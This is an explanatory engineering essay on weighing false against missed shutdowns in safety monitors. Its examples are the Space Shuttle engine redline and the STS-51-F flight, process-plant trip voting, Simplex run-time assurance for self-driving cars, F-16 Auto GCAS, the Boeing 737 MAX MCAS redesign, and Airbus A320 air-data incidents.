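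The order of events matters, because a false vote shuts the engine down only if the other sensor has already failed. Howell therefore calculated the probabilities of 12 possible sequences. Grouped by outcome, they are as follows for one engine with the old sensors:

| Events in a 520-second firing | Controller's response | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor failure, no overheating | Keeps running | 89.27% |
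| One sensor fails, no overheating | Keeps running | 9.37% |
| Both sensors fail without causing a shutdown, no overheating | Keeps running, unprotected | 0.21% |
| Overheating with both sensors working | Shuts down correctly | 1.08% |
| Overheating after one sensor has failed | Shuts down correctly | 0.039% |
| One sensor fails, then the other votes falsely | Shuts down needlessly | 0.038% |
| Overheating after both sensors have failed | Keeps running, overheating undetected | 0.0005% |

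(The paper misprints one of the two components of the 0.038% as ten times too small, but its totals and a simulation of 60 million firings confirm the larger value.)

About 1.15% of firings end in an automatic shutdown, and 0.038 divided by 1.15 is 3.3%, the share of shutdowns that are needless. A newer sensor improved every figure:

| | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Needless shutdown, per engine | 0.00038 | 0.000055 |
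| Undetected overheating, per engine | 0.000005 | 0.0000007 |
| Needless shutdown, three engines | 0.00114 | 0.00016 |
| Undetected overheating, three engines | 0.000016 | 0.000002 |
| Share of shutdowns that are needless | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The new sensor failed a little over a third as often as the old one. Needless shutdowns fell sevenfold because each one requires two sensor failures, which makes their rate proportional to the square of the sensor's failure rate.

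Without the redline, there was a 3.3% chance that at least one of the three engines would overheat unchecked during a launch. With the old sensors, the redline cut that risk about 2,100-fold but added a 0.11% risk of a needless shutdown. Howell treated unchecked overheating and a needless shutdown as equally bad and added their probabilities. By this measure, the redline reduced the total risk 29-fold with the old sensors and 199-fold with the new ones, and Howell strongly recommended flying with the redline.

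With the old sensors, flying without the redline would be better only if a needless shutdown were more than about 29 times as bad as undetected overheating. NASA considered the undetected failure worse. *Critical Item List* (Clark, 1986) gives the consequence of a redline shutdown caused by turbine trouble as a cancelled or aborted mission, and that of an undetected turbine failure as possible loss of the vehicle.

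The 3.3% average combines two kinds of shutdown that the controller treated alike, though they differ greatly in how often they are correct. In Howell's model, a shutdown while both sensors are working is always correct. Once one sensor has failed, the probability of a correct shutdown is 0.039% and that of a needless one is 0.038%, so a vote from the remaining sensor is about as likely to be false as true.

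### Where the estimate is weak

Howell assumed that the two sensors failed independently. An old sensor had about a 0.8% chance of casting a false vote during a launch. If 5% of those false votes came from a cause that affected both sensors, needless shutdowns would double.

The base rate depends on a judgement about which of the 28 overheating events could happen in flight. If the true rate were ten times lower, about 25% of shutdowns with the old sensors would be needless instead of 3.3%, and the redline would still cut the total risk, but threefold instead of 29-fold.

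The figures for the new sensor come from only two failures in about 18 hours of operation. Neither was a false vote, so Howell assumed that false votes made up the same share of failures as with the old sensor. At the old sensor's rate, there would have been about six failures in that time. The new sensor was probably better, but two failures are too few to show by how much.

Another assumption is that detecting a fault prevents damage. Maul and Bosch count 45 failures, 27 of them major, in more than 1,200 test firings of the engine, despite its redlines. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2000) describes a ground test in which the fuel turbine exceeded its temperature limit, by then 760 °C, and the test ended after 5.2 seconds. The alarm was correct, but the turbine was still damaged. Howell's count of detected events is therefore an upper limit on the number of engines the redline would save.

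### STS-51-F

A needless shutdown had happened in flight two years before Howell's paper. On 29 July 1985, the Shuttle *Challenger* took off on mission STS-51-F with seven people and the Spacelab 2 laboratory. The times below come mainly from NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985).

| Minutes and seconds after lift-off | Event | Automatic shutdown of engines 2 and 3 |
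|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Sensor A on engine 1 begins to fail, then drifts | Active |
| 3:41 | Sensor B on engine 1 fails | Active |
| 5:43 | Sensor A crosses the redline and engine 1 shuts down | Inhibited by the Shuttle's computers |
| 7:00 | *Challenger* can now reach a runway in Europe on one engine | Active again |
| 8:13 | Sensor B on engine 3 crosses the redline | Active |
| 8:16 | The same sensor passes the limit for impossible readings | Active |
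| 8:45 | Mission Control tells the crew to inhibit shutdowns | Inhibited |
| 9:42 | The remaining engines stop as planned | – |

Engine 1's sensors failed as described in the needless-shutdown row of Howell's table. The controller detected that sensor B was faulty, which left it relying on sensor A alone. Sensor A's reading then drifted above the redline but stayed below the limit for impossible values, and the controller shut the engine down.

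NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in a space centre's newsletter, describes what happened in Mission Control. Jenny Howard, who was monitoring the engines, reported that the centre engine had shut down. Flight controllers worked out that *Challenger* could still reach a low orbit on two engines and told the crew to select that option. About 25 seconds after the engine stopped, the Shuttle began burning two tonnes of manoeuvring propellant to reduce its weight. If the engine had stopped slightly earlier, the crew might have had to land in Spain.

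When engine 1 stopped, the Shuttle's main computers automatically blocked redline shutdowns on the other two engines so that another sensor failure couldn't stop a second engine. At seven minutes, *Challenger* was fast enough to cross the Atlantic on one engine and land, so Howard had the crew switch the redlines back on.

Just after eight minutes, *Challenger* was now going too fast to make such a landing and still drop its external fuel tank in a safe place. Seconds later, sensor B on engine 3 failed. Three of the six fuel-turbine sensors were now bad, and the last working one on engine 3 was reading close to the redline. If that reading crossed the redline, it alone would be enough to shut the engine down.

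Howard called "limits to inhibit". The flight director, Cleon Lacefield, repeated the instruction to the astronaut who spoke to the crew, and the commander, Gordon Fullerton, moved the switch. Both engines ran for another minute and stopped on schedule. *Challenger* was 34 metres per second short of its target speed, a shortfall its manoeuvring engines could make up. The crew later raised the orbit and flew a day longer than planned.

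Afterwards, engineers found that engine 1 had probably been healthy. An overheating pump should have changed the position of an oxygen valve and the pressure at the pump's outlet, and both were normal. The controller had both measurements, but the redline did not use them. Simulations support checking the valve position. When Maul and Bosch simulated a less efficient fuel pump and turbine, the discharge temperature rose and the controller opened the oxygen valve further.

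Even so, shutting down engine 1 was reasonable given the evidence the redline used. On Howell's figures, a lone sensor's vote to shut down has about an even chance of being correct. With two other engines running and an orbit within reach, a needless shutdown would do far less harm than an engine explosion, so shutting down was justified even if the chance of a real fault was well below 50%.

### Was it right to inhibit the second shutdown?

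The reasons for and against shutdown were both different for engine 3. Its remaining sensor had not yet signaled for a shutdown, so Howard had to decide whether that signal should count if it came.

An overheating reading from a lone sensor again starts with about even odds of being real. But Howard could also see the other engine measurements, and they looked good. As an invented example, suppose those measurements would stay normal in one out of ten cases of real overheating and in nearly every case of a bad sensor. The odds would then shift from even to about 10 to 1 in favour of a bad sensor.

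At Howell's rates, independent failures would disable three or more of the six sensors in only about one launch in 450. Three had already failed on this flight, which suggested a common cause that would make a fourth failure more likely. If that cause made a false vote five times as likely, the odds in favor of a false vote would rise to 50 to 1, and the probability of real overheating would be about 2%.

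The sensor design also had a known weakness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*, the engine's manufacturer had begun investigating sensor failures in November 1983, after sensors in test firings gave readings far above any plausible temperature. Its metallurgists found that a high-temperature joining process during manufacture had made the platinum wire brittle. Three sensors had failed on earlier launches, but never two on the same launch. A redesigned sensor was almost ready and flew on the next mission.

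The consequences of a wrong decision are harder to estimate. If engine 3 really was overheating, leaving it running could have destroyed the Shuttle. If it was healthy, shutting it down would have left the Shuttle with one engine, and controllers believed at the time that it needed two. *Abort to Orbit* (Crawford, 1985) excerpts an *Aviation Week* report in which Lacefield says, based on later analysis, that *Challenger* could still have reached a "safe but tenuous orbit" on one engine, but that its 39-ton tank would have fallen on a populated part of Europe.

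The decision was justified given what the controllers knew. They thought either mistake could kill the crew, which puts the threshold somewhere near 50%, and the probability of a real fault was far lower. Lacefield's later assessment makes the answer less clear. If an explosion was 50 times as bad as a tenuous orbit and a falling tank, the threshold would be about 2%, close to the estimated probability of a real fault. In either case, the decision depended on the valve, the pressures and the pattern of failures. If the valve on engine 3 had also moved, inhibiting the shutdown would have been a serious mistake.

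Howard could still have asked the crew to stop the engine by hand. NASA's newsletter describes the decision as a gamble that a person could react as fast as a computer, but that was unlikely. The controller needed 40 milliseconds to recognise a vote, while an instruction from Howard had to pass through two other people before it reached the commander. Manual shutdown could have helped if the engine deteriorated slowly, but probably not if the turbine failed suddenly.

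The safe outcome does not prove the decision was right. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, praised Howard's call but cautioned against saying it had saved the Shuttle, since nobody could know whether the sensor would have shut the engine down. NASA's mission report says the last sensor stayed within its limits. If so, engine 3 would have kept running with the redline active.

### When no alarm justifies a shutdown

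NASA's *Booster Standard Console Procedures* (2005) describes a three-position cockpit switch that controls the engines' shutdown limits, or redlines. "Enable" keeps the redlines active on every engine, and "inhibit" turns them all off. "Auto", the normal setting at launch, keeps them active until one engine stops, then turns them off for the others until the crew intervenes.

The procedures state the trade-off openly. They weigh the risk that an engine will fail catastrophically without its redlines against the risk of an emergency descent after losing two engines. The *Shuttle Crew Operations Manual* says that such a descent would take the Shuttle to the limits of its structure and flight controls. Controllers would inhibit shutdowns in these situations, among others:

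- One engine is out, sensors have failed, and one more sensor failure could needlessly stop another engine.
- Two engines are out, so the last one has to keep running.
- Two hydraulic systems have failed, and losing an engine could make the Shuttle uncontrollable.
- One engine is out and another is leaking the helium that keeps its oxygen and hot gas apart.

The helium leak differs from STS-51-F because the fault is real. The procedures still allow the engine to run past its redline, because the limit includes a safety margin and the alternative may be losing the vehicle and crew. In the equation, C_miss measures how much worse it is to leave a failing engine running than to shut it down. If shutting it down is worse, C_miss is negative and no value of π can satisfy the condition, so even a perfect alarm would not change the decision.

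Inhibiting a redline also requires a plan for restoring it, because the right setting can change during a flight. On STS-51-F, controllers switched the redlines back on as soon as *Challenger* could land on one engine. The sensors were no more reliable than before, but a needless shutdown had become less dangerous, so weaker evidence was enough to justify shutting an engine down.

Better sensors reduce the need for such decisions. By 2005, each engine had four sensors for this temperature instead of two, and a shutdown still required every qualified sensor to agree. A single drifting sensor could stop an engine only after the other three had failed. An early vibration monitor could not distinguish a bad sensor from a failing pump, so NASA refused to let it trigger shutdowns.

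### Machines that can stop safely

*Challenger* had also been through the opposite case on 12 July, 17 days before the flight. All three of its engines had ignited on the launch pad when a coolant valve on engine 2 closed too slowly, and the launch stopped before lift-off. On the pad, a needless shutdown delays the launch, while a missed fault could destroy the vehicle moments later, so even weak evidence is enough to justify a shutdown. After lift-off, the same valve reading would have to meet a much higher threshold.

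Most process plants, like the Shuttle on its pad, can be shut down and safely left that way. For a plant, this means closing the feed valves, turning off the heat and releasing the pressure. Engineers can use valves that spring to the safe position when they lose power or signal, so that a failure in the protective system itself stops the plant.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely. A pilot can shut down one of two engines if the other works, as the King Air pilot did near Broome, but shutting down the second is far more dangerous. An airliner's flight computers must keep running, so their monitors can only disqualify a sensor, switch to a backup or limit what the controls may do. Satellites are in between, because safe mode interrupts their work but usually preserves the spacecraft.

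A plant should not shut down too readily, even if it can do so safely. A trip loses production and may waste the material in process, and cooling and reheating add wear to the equipment. Restarting also takes the plant through temperatures and pressures at which it rarely operates. C_false is therefore above zero, though small compared with the cost of an explosion.

### Setting a trip in a process plant

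Engineers can adjust the balance between false shutdowns and missed or late ones by changing the limit, the persistence time or the number of votes. Suppose the pressure in a vessel can rise by 0.5 bar per second and the vessel may burst at 20 bar. If the trip limit is 14 bar, the vessel could burst 12 seconds after the pressure crosses it. If the valve takes 7 seconds to close and the designers want 2 seconds in reserve, the monitor has 3 seconds to detect the high pressure and confirm that it is real.

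Lowering the limit to 13 bar adds 2 seconds, which the designers could use for a longer persistence requirement, so that brief spikes cause fewer trips. But if normal operation sometimes reaches 12.8 bar, the margin is only 0.2 bar, and harmless fluctuations or a small sensor bias could cause more needless trips.

The choice of voting arrangement depends more directly on the costs of a needless trip and a missed one. The next table applies the earlier formulas for voting and common-cause failures, again with invented numbers. It assumes that dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years, and that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing it and gives ten false votes per million hours. A repair takes 100 hours, and 15% of failures of each type have a common cause. A needless trip costs $1 million and a missed one $1 billion.

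| Votes needed for a trip | Needless trips, cost per year | Missed trips, cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | $88,000 | $1,000,000 | $1.1 million |
| Either of two | $162,000 | $157,000 | $320,000 |
| Both of two | $13,000 | $1,840,000 | $1.9 million |
| Any two of three | $14,000 | $172,000 | $190,000 |

Requiring both of two sensors to signal a trip, as the Shuttle's controller did, is the worst choice for this plant. It nearly eliminates needless trips, but those were not the main expense. Requiring any two of three sensors costs the least, before counting the price of the third sensor. Tripping on either of two sensors misses slightly fewer dangerous events, but the extra needless trips would be worth it only if a missed trip cost more than about 10,000 times as much as a needless one.

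When a sensor fails in a two-out-of-three system, designers have to choose whether, until someone repairs it, either remaining sensor can shut the machine down alone or both must agree. For a plant with a safe stopped state, it is usually better to let either sensor trip it, because a needless shutdown does less harm than a missed one. An aircraft with no safe alternative may need to require both to agree.

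Plants also inhibit trips, usually with a bypass. A low-flow trip, for example, would prevent a pump from starting, because the flow is zero until the pump runs. Technicians may also bypass a sensor to test it. Because a plant, unlike the shuttle on STS-51-F, has the option to stop, a bypass should last no longer than the task that requires it, and another measurement should cover the danger in the meantime.

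Ye warns that frequent needless trips can also lead operators to bypass a system without a good reason. In the example, "either of two" causes about 12 times as many needless trips as "any two of three". If those trips led operators to bypass the "either of two" system for 76 minutes a year, it would lose its small advantage in missed trips.

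## When a monitor may override the controller

A monitor on a machine that cannot safely stop can still override the controller, for example by braking a car whose driving software has commanded it to accelerate.

The usual design has two controllers. The main one performs well but is too complex for engineers to verify fully, perhaps because it contains a neural network. The backup does something simple, such as braking to a stop, which engineers can check thoroughly. A monitor switches from the main controller to the backup when the machine gets too close to danger. Part of the appeal is that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to its co-author Lui Sha, who introduced it as the Simplex architecture. Engineers also call it run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance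 for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes F3269, the first standard that the standards body ASTM issued for using it in unmanned aircraft.

### How the switch works

The monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It estimates the machine's state, such as its position and speed, from the sensors.
2. It predicts the state that the main controller's next command would lead to.
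3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it switches to the backup.
5. While the backup is in control, it checks whether the main controller can take over again.

Step 3 is necessary because damage can become unavoidable before it occurs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which can't brake in time. The monitor has to act while the backup still has time to work.

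Engineers can calculate the safe combinations of position and speed in advance, but this is difficult for complex machines. The monitor can instead simulate the backup during operation. The simulated path must end in a state the machine can maintain, such as standing still for a car or circling in clear air for an aeroplane. The longer the path, the more a small error in the starting state can distort the prediction.

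If the main controller takes over again as soon as the margin is positive, it may repeat the command that caused the override, and the car will alternate between braking and accelerating. This wears out the brakes and alarms the passengers. A "latched" monitor avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the machine meets a separate condition, such as having stopped. But one false reading can then stop a car in traffic. A compromise is to set the margin for returning control higher than the margin that triggers the override.

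Another option is to change the command only as much as safety requires, so that the car brakes gently at first and harder as the margin shrinks. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second version of the ASTM standard allows for such designs.

### Sensor error in the switching distance

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup brakes at a deceleration a, after a delay τ that covers the monitor's calculations and the response of the brakes. The car needs a distance of

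D = vτ + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, D is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. With perfect sensors, the monitor could wait until the obstacle was 50 metres away.

Now let the distance reading be wrong by up to e and the speed reading by up to u. In the worst case, the obstacle is nearer than it appears and the car is faster. The monitor therefore has to switch when the measured distance falls to

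D = e + (v + u)τ + (v + u)²/2a

With error bounds of 2 metres and 1 metre per second, this is 2 + 10.5 + 44.1 = 56.6 metres.

The extra distance causes needless overrides, because the main controller might have braked in time by itself. Suppose the controller starts braking 70 metres from the obstacle on average, with a standard deviation of 6 metres, and the monitor does not intervene once braking has started. About once in 2,300 approaches, the controller would start braking less than 50 metres away, and only the override would prevent a collision. All other overrides are needless. The table assumes that the readings happen to be accurate, so the error bounds alone cause the increase.

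| Bound on distance error | Bound on speed error | Switching distance | Approaches with a needless override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 m | None |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 56.6 m | 1.2% |
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 64.4 m | 17% |

With the smaller bounds, the monitor makes about 29 needless overrides for each one that prevents a collision, and with the larger bounds it makes about 400. As with a shutdown, whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

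The bounds cover normal errors but not sensor faults. If the distance sensor develops a bias and reads 8 metres too far, a monitor that switches at 56.6 metres will switch when the obstacle is 48.6 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 13 km/h. If the sensor reads 8 metres too near, the car won't hit anything, but the monitor will override needlessly in 18% of approaches.

A monitor that detects a possible sensor fault can widen the bounds and also slow the car. With the larger bounds in the table, reducing the speed from 20 to 18.4 metres per second brings the switching distance back to 56.6 metres.

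van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, note that most research on guaranteed-safe controllers assumes that the true state is known. Their method surrounds the predicted backup path with an envelope that allows for the estimation error, and requires the whole envelope to be safe. The envelope also has to allow for the backup's own mistakes, since the backup steers by the same imperfect estimate. The resulting guarantee depends on a known limit to the measurement noise, so a sensor that drifts past the limit invalidates it.

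*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds that a suitably designed controller keeps its original guarantee when the error is small. With a larger error, the guarantee applies only to an enlarged region, which for the car could mean stopping a little beyond the intended line. Engineers can tune the controller to tolerate more error, but too much tolerance makes its commands fluctuate sharply when the estimate changes slightly.

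### Braking for obstacles in the next lane

A backup that has too little information about the scene can also override the controller needlessly. Bansal and colleagues started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a neural network drives the car and a simpler program checks lidar data for obstacles. The simpler program is certain to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the program brakes the car to a full stop. But it treats everything in view as being in the car's path, so it may also brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

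The new design lets the simpler program use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The program brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. Designers normally avoid giving a monitor information from the system it checks, but Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so does no harm here if the network's lane detection works independently of its obstacle detection and only the obstacle detection fails.

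When a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together, the new design is riskier than the old one. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing a failure by itself, a missed obstacle has an 80% chance, and a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the simpler program. By the paper's formulas, the probability of failure is then 50% with the old design, 70% with the new one and 90% with no monitor.

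The proof also assumes that all obstacles are stationary and that no sensor fails. Bansal and colleagues leave sensor failures to other methods, so a car with this design would still need a separate check on its lidar. Avoiding a collision may not be enough. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such monitors check only immediate dangers and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its trip.

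### Limits on the F-16's automatic recovery

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Then its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers of Auto GCAS unexpectedly ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. If the navigation sensors failed, for instance, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore does not act when a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection until the failure clears. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and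 the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, engineers do not count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An aircraft diving at 200 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time, so an altitude error of 100 metres would use up a third of it.

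The developers had good reason to avoid false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved a powerful control surface in response to a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) describes MCAS and its redesign in its final review of the aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow, and Boeing added MCAS to correct this. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

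Like the backup controller in a Simplex design, MCAS raised the question of how far an automatic function should be able to act against the pilots, although it was not itself a backup controller. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, by up to 2.5° at low speed, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or disable it with two cutout switches between the seats. But when they released the trim switches, MCAS reset, and if the angle-of-attack reading was still high, it issued another nose-down command five seconds later.

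Each command moved the stabiliser further, whatever its current position. If the pilots reversed only 1° of each 2.5° command, three commands would leave the stabiliser 4.5° from where it started. Repeated commands could move it so far that pulling back on the column could not keep the nose up.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Technicians had miscalibrated a replacement angle-of-attack sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. The aircraft's air data system marks a signal with this kind of bias as valid. On many aircraft, the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors also did not work, because it functioned only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

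The same aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, but that crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure using existing procedures. On 7 November, it ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure as an interim measure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA found that in both accidents, false data from one angle-of-attack sensor had activated MCAS.

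### Boeing's redesign

After the second accident, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew respond to a stabiliser failure. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS.

The software now compares the left and right angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. It doesn't matter which sensor is wrong if the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with and without MCAS and found that it met the rules in both cases.

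Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for sensor tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. Smaller errors can pass this check, so the software also takes the median of the two current readings and its previous result. If the left sensor stays at 3° while the right one swings between 0° and 8°, the result settles at 3°. A steady error can still affect the result. If the right sensor reads 5° too high and the true angle falls from 10° to 3°, the result falls only to 8°.

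MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and each activation can produce at most 2.5° of total movement. Using the trim switches no longer resets it. The angle must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can activate again.

The software compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The limit leaves enough movement in the elevators for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

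These limits also make a failed sensor easier to tolerate. If the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one angle-of-attack sensor, MCAS keeps running on the other. MCAS then relies on a single sensor again, but a second failure on the same flight is very unlikely and could cause only one nose-down command. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the interim order of November 2018.

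### Errors inside the computer

Comparing sensors cannot reveal an error in the computer that uses their readings. Boeing therefore also made the MAX's two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands. If one computer detects that the other's commands have differed from its own calculation for a total of one second, it takes over and blocks them.

A more recent case shows why such checks matter. In late 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from the crew. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* links this to a JetBlue flight on 30 October that diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital. On 28 November, the European regulator EASA issued an emergency directive for the A320 family, requiring airlines to replace or modify, before the next flight, one version of the elevator aileron computer, which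 helps move the control surfaces. Aviation Daily's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) puts the number of aircraft at about 6,000.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that, in the worst case, an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The directive does not mention corrupted data, but the manufacturer, Airbus (2025), said its analysis had shown that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need.

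If Airbus is right, healthy sensors that agreed with one another would not have prevented the event. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, so the movement did not trigger a disconnection. A check on the command, such as a limit on how far or how fast it may move the elevators, can help whether the error began in a sensor or in a computer. The limit must still allow emergency manoeuvres.

### Alternatives to acting on doubtful data

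When a monitor doubts the data behind an override, it has several alternatives:

| Response | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the function | False data can no longer cause a command | The machine loses the function, perhaps when it needs it |
| Switch to a simpler control mode | The machine keeps operating | Lower performance, and the simpler mode needs good data too |
| Hold the last good value | Control continues smoothly through a brief fault | The value becomes less accurate with time |

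Disconnecting a function is best when the machine can operate without it, as the MAX can without MCAS. Disconnecting an autopilot is riskier because the crew must take over at once, but leaving it on can be worse. In some modes, the MAX's autopilot used to keep following its planned path even as the aircraft slowed towards a stall, and could command the nose up. In most of these modes, the new software disconnects the autopilot one second after the stall warning begins.

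A simpler mode suits a machine that has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which handles an emergency and then returns control, from a reversionary controller, which takes over for the rest of the task. A car whose camera may be faulty could continue slowly using lidar and a basic obstacle detector. This would not help if the lidar were faulty, so the system has to isolate the fault before choosing a mode.

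Holding the last value works only briefly. If the car in the braking example loses its distance sensor and keeps using the last reading, the distance is wrong by 20 metres after one second. The car can reduce this error by subtracting the distance it has travelled since that reading, which it can calculate from its speed. With a speed error of up to 1 metre per second, the bound on the distance error grows from 2 to 5 metres in three seconds, and the switching distance rises from 56.6 to 59.6 metres.

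The monitor also needs a safe way to end the hold, which the computers on Qantas flight 72 lacked. A car could wait for several consistent readings before using the sensor again. It could start braking if those readings do not arrive before the growing error bound uses up the car's safety margin.

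## When the system should hand the decision to a person

A monitor that cannot choose a response can pass the decision to a person. This works only if the person has enough time to decide, the right information, and few enough other tasks to focus on the decision. The machine must also stay safe until the person responds.

Waiting has a price. Let p_m be the probability that the machine would decide wrongly and p_h the probability that a person would. If a wrong decision costs C and each minute of waiting costs k, asking is worthwhile when the expected wait W, in minutes, satisfies

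(p_m − p_h)C > kW

Suppose a car at a junction would decide wrongly once in 1,000 times and a person once in 5,000, and that a wrong decision is as bad as blocking the junction for 2,500 minutes. Asking a person then avoids an expected harm equal to (0.001 − 0.0002) × 2,500 = 2 minutes of blocking, so the car should ask only if it expects an answer within that time. Otherwise it should decide by itself or move out of the way.

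How often a person makes mistakes depends on what the machine shows them and when. In 2015 the crew of an Airbus A320 had plenty of time, but the alert they needed came late, and its instructions led them to the wrong sensor.

### Eight minutes to find an alert

On the morning of 12 September 2015, the A320 left Perth for a mining airfield with 139 passengers and nine crew. ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning involving an Airbus A320* attributes the unreliable airspeed readings to water in the aircraft's three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft calculates its airspeed from the difference between that pressure and the pressure of the surrounding air. Dirt had blocked at least one of the two small drain holes in each probe.

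If water seals a probe during a climb, the pressure inside stays the same while the outside pressure falls, so the indicated speed rises. In a descent, the indicated speed drops. A probe fully sealed at 250 knots and 8,500 feet would read about 30 knots too high after another 1,000 feet of climb.

The first signs came before the aircraft moved, when the probe's heater warmed the trapped air and the captain's airspeed reading rose to 110 knots. The warning computer then behaved as if the aircraft had just landed and issued alerts about the parking brake and an engine that the crew had not yet started. The captain blamed the alerts on the batteries, which had gone flat overnight.

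| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:50 | Flight computers reject the standby airspeed during the take-off run |
| 06:54:39 | The automatic thrust control disconnects at about 8,000 feet |
| 06:54:50 | The two remaining airspeeds disagree, the autopilot disconnects and several alerts appear |
| About 07:00 | The captain's airspeed becomes correct again |
| About 07:03 | The crew first mention the air data alert |
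| 07:43 | The captain's airspeed reads low during the descent |
| 07:55 | A stall warning sounds for six seconds |
| 08:00 | The aircraft lands |

The crew needed to see the alert "NAV ADR DISAGREE", which means that the air data sources disagree about either airspeed or angle of attack. The message area had room for seven lines, which were taken up by a red autopilot alert, followed by an engine alert and its procedure. Airbus had ranked engine alerts above air data alerts of the same colour, so the air data alert was off the bottom of the screen. The crew could have scrolled down to it, but nothing they could see was urgent enough to make them look.

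They were also busy. The captain was flying by hand in cloud, holding the nose 10° up because some of the usual speed guidance had disappeared. About two minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain asked the first officer to start on the alerts. Calls from air traffic control interrupted them, and almost eight and a half minutes had passed before they reached the air data alert.

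Its procedure required the crew to compare the three airspeeds. If the speeds disagreed, the crew were to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. If the speeds agreed, the fault had to be in the angle of attack, and there was a "risk of undue stall warning". The first officer read out 250 knots from all three displays. The captain's airspeed had been wrong by up to 60 knots during the climb, but it had recovered about three minutes earlier.

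The crew briefly doubted the result. The first officer read out 5° and 6° and said there was no discrepancy, but those figures were pitch angles. The angle-of-attack values were on a page of another display, which the procedure did not mention. Some of the flight control computers had already identified airspeed as the source of the disagreement. They required this information to select the right backup control mode, but the aircraft had no message for reporting it to the crew.

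The pilots had another chance to recognize the problem during the descent, when the captain's airspeed reading fell from 230 to 190 knots in just over a minute. Both pilots noticed that it differed from the other two readings and switched the captain's display to the standby source, but they did not connect the event with the earlier alert. A separate alert for differing airspeeds could have helped, but the original alert was still active and suppressed it.

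The stall warning sounded at 2,550 feet as the aircraft turned towards the runway. The captain repeatedly called "disregard" and continued the turn. Airbus later concluded that the warning was real. The threshold was 8°, and the one sensor with usable recorded data showed 7.4°. A side gust had probably pushed the standby sensor, whose readings the flight recorder did not store, past the threshold.

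The belief was dangerous, but this incident tested it only mildly because the aircraft had not stalled. The ATSB advises crews to treat any stall warning as valid, especially near the ground, because they have no ready way to check it. Responding is also safer because losing some height to a false warning is less serious than the loss of the aircraft that can follow from ignoring a real one.

High workload does not fully explain the misdiagnosis. In April 2012, the crew of an Airbus A321 made the same mistake on a flight with no stall warning. They recognised that their airspeed readings had become unreliable, but the readings had recovered by the time they ran the same procedure, and it led them to diagnose an angle-of-attack fault.

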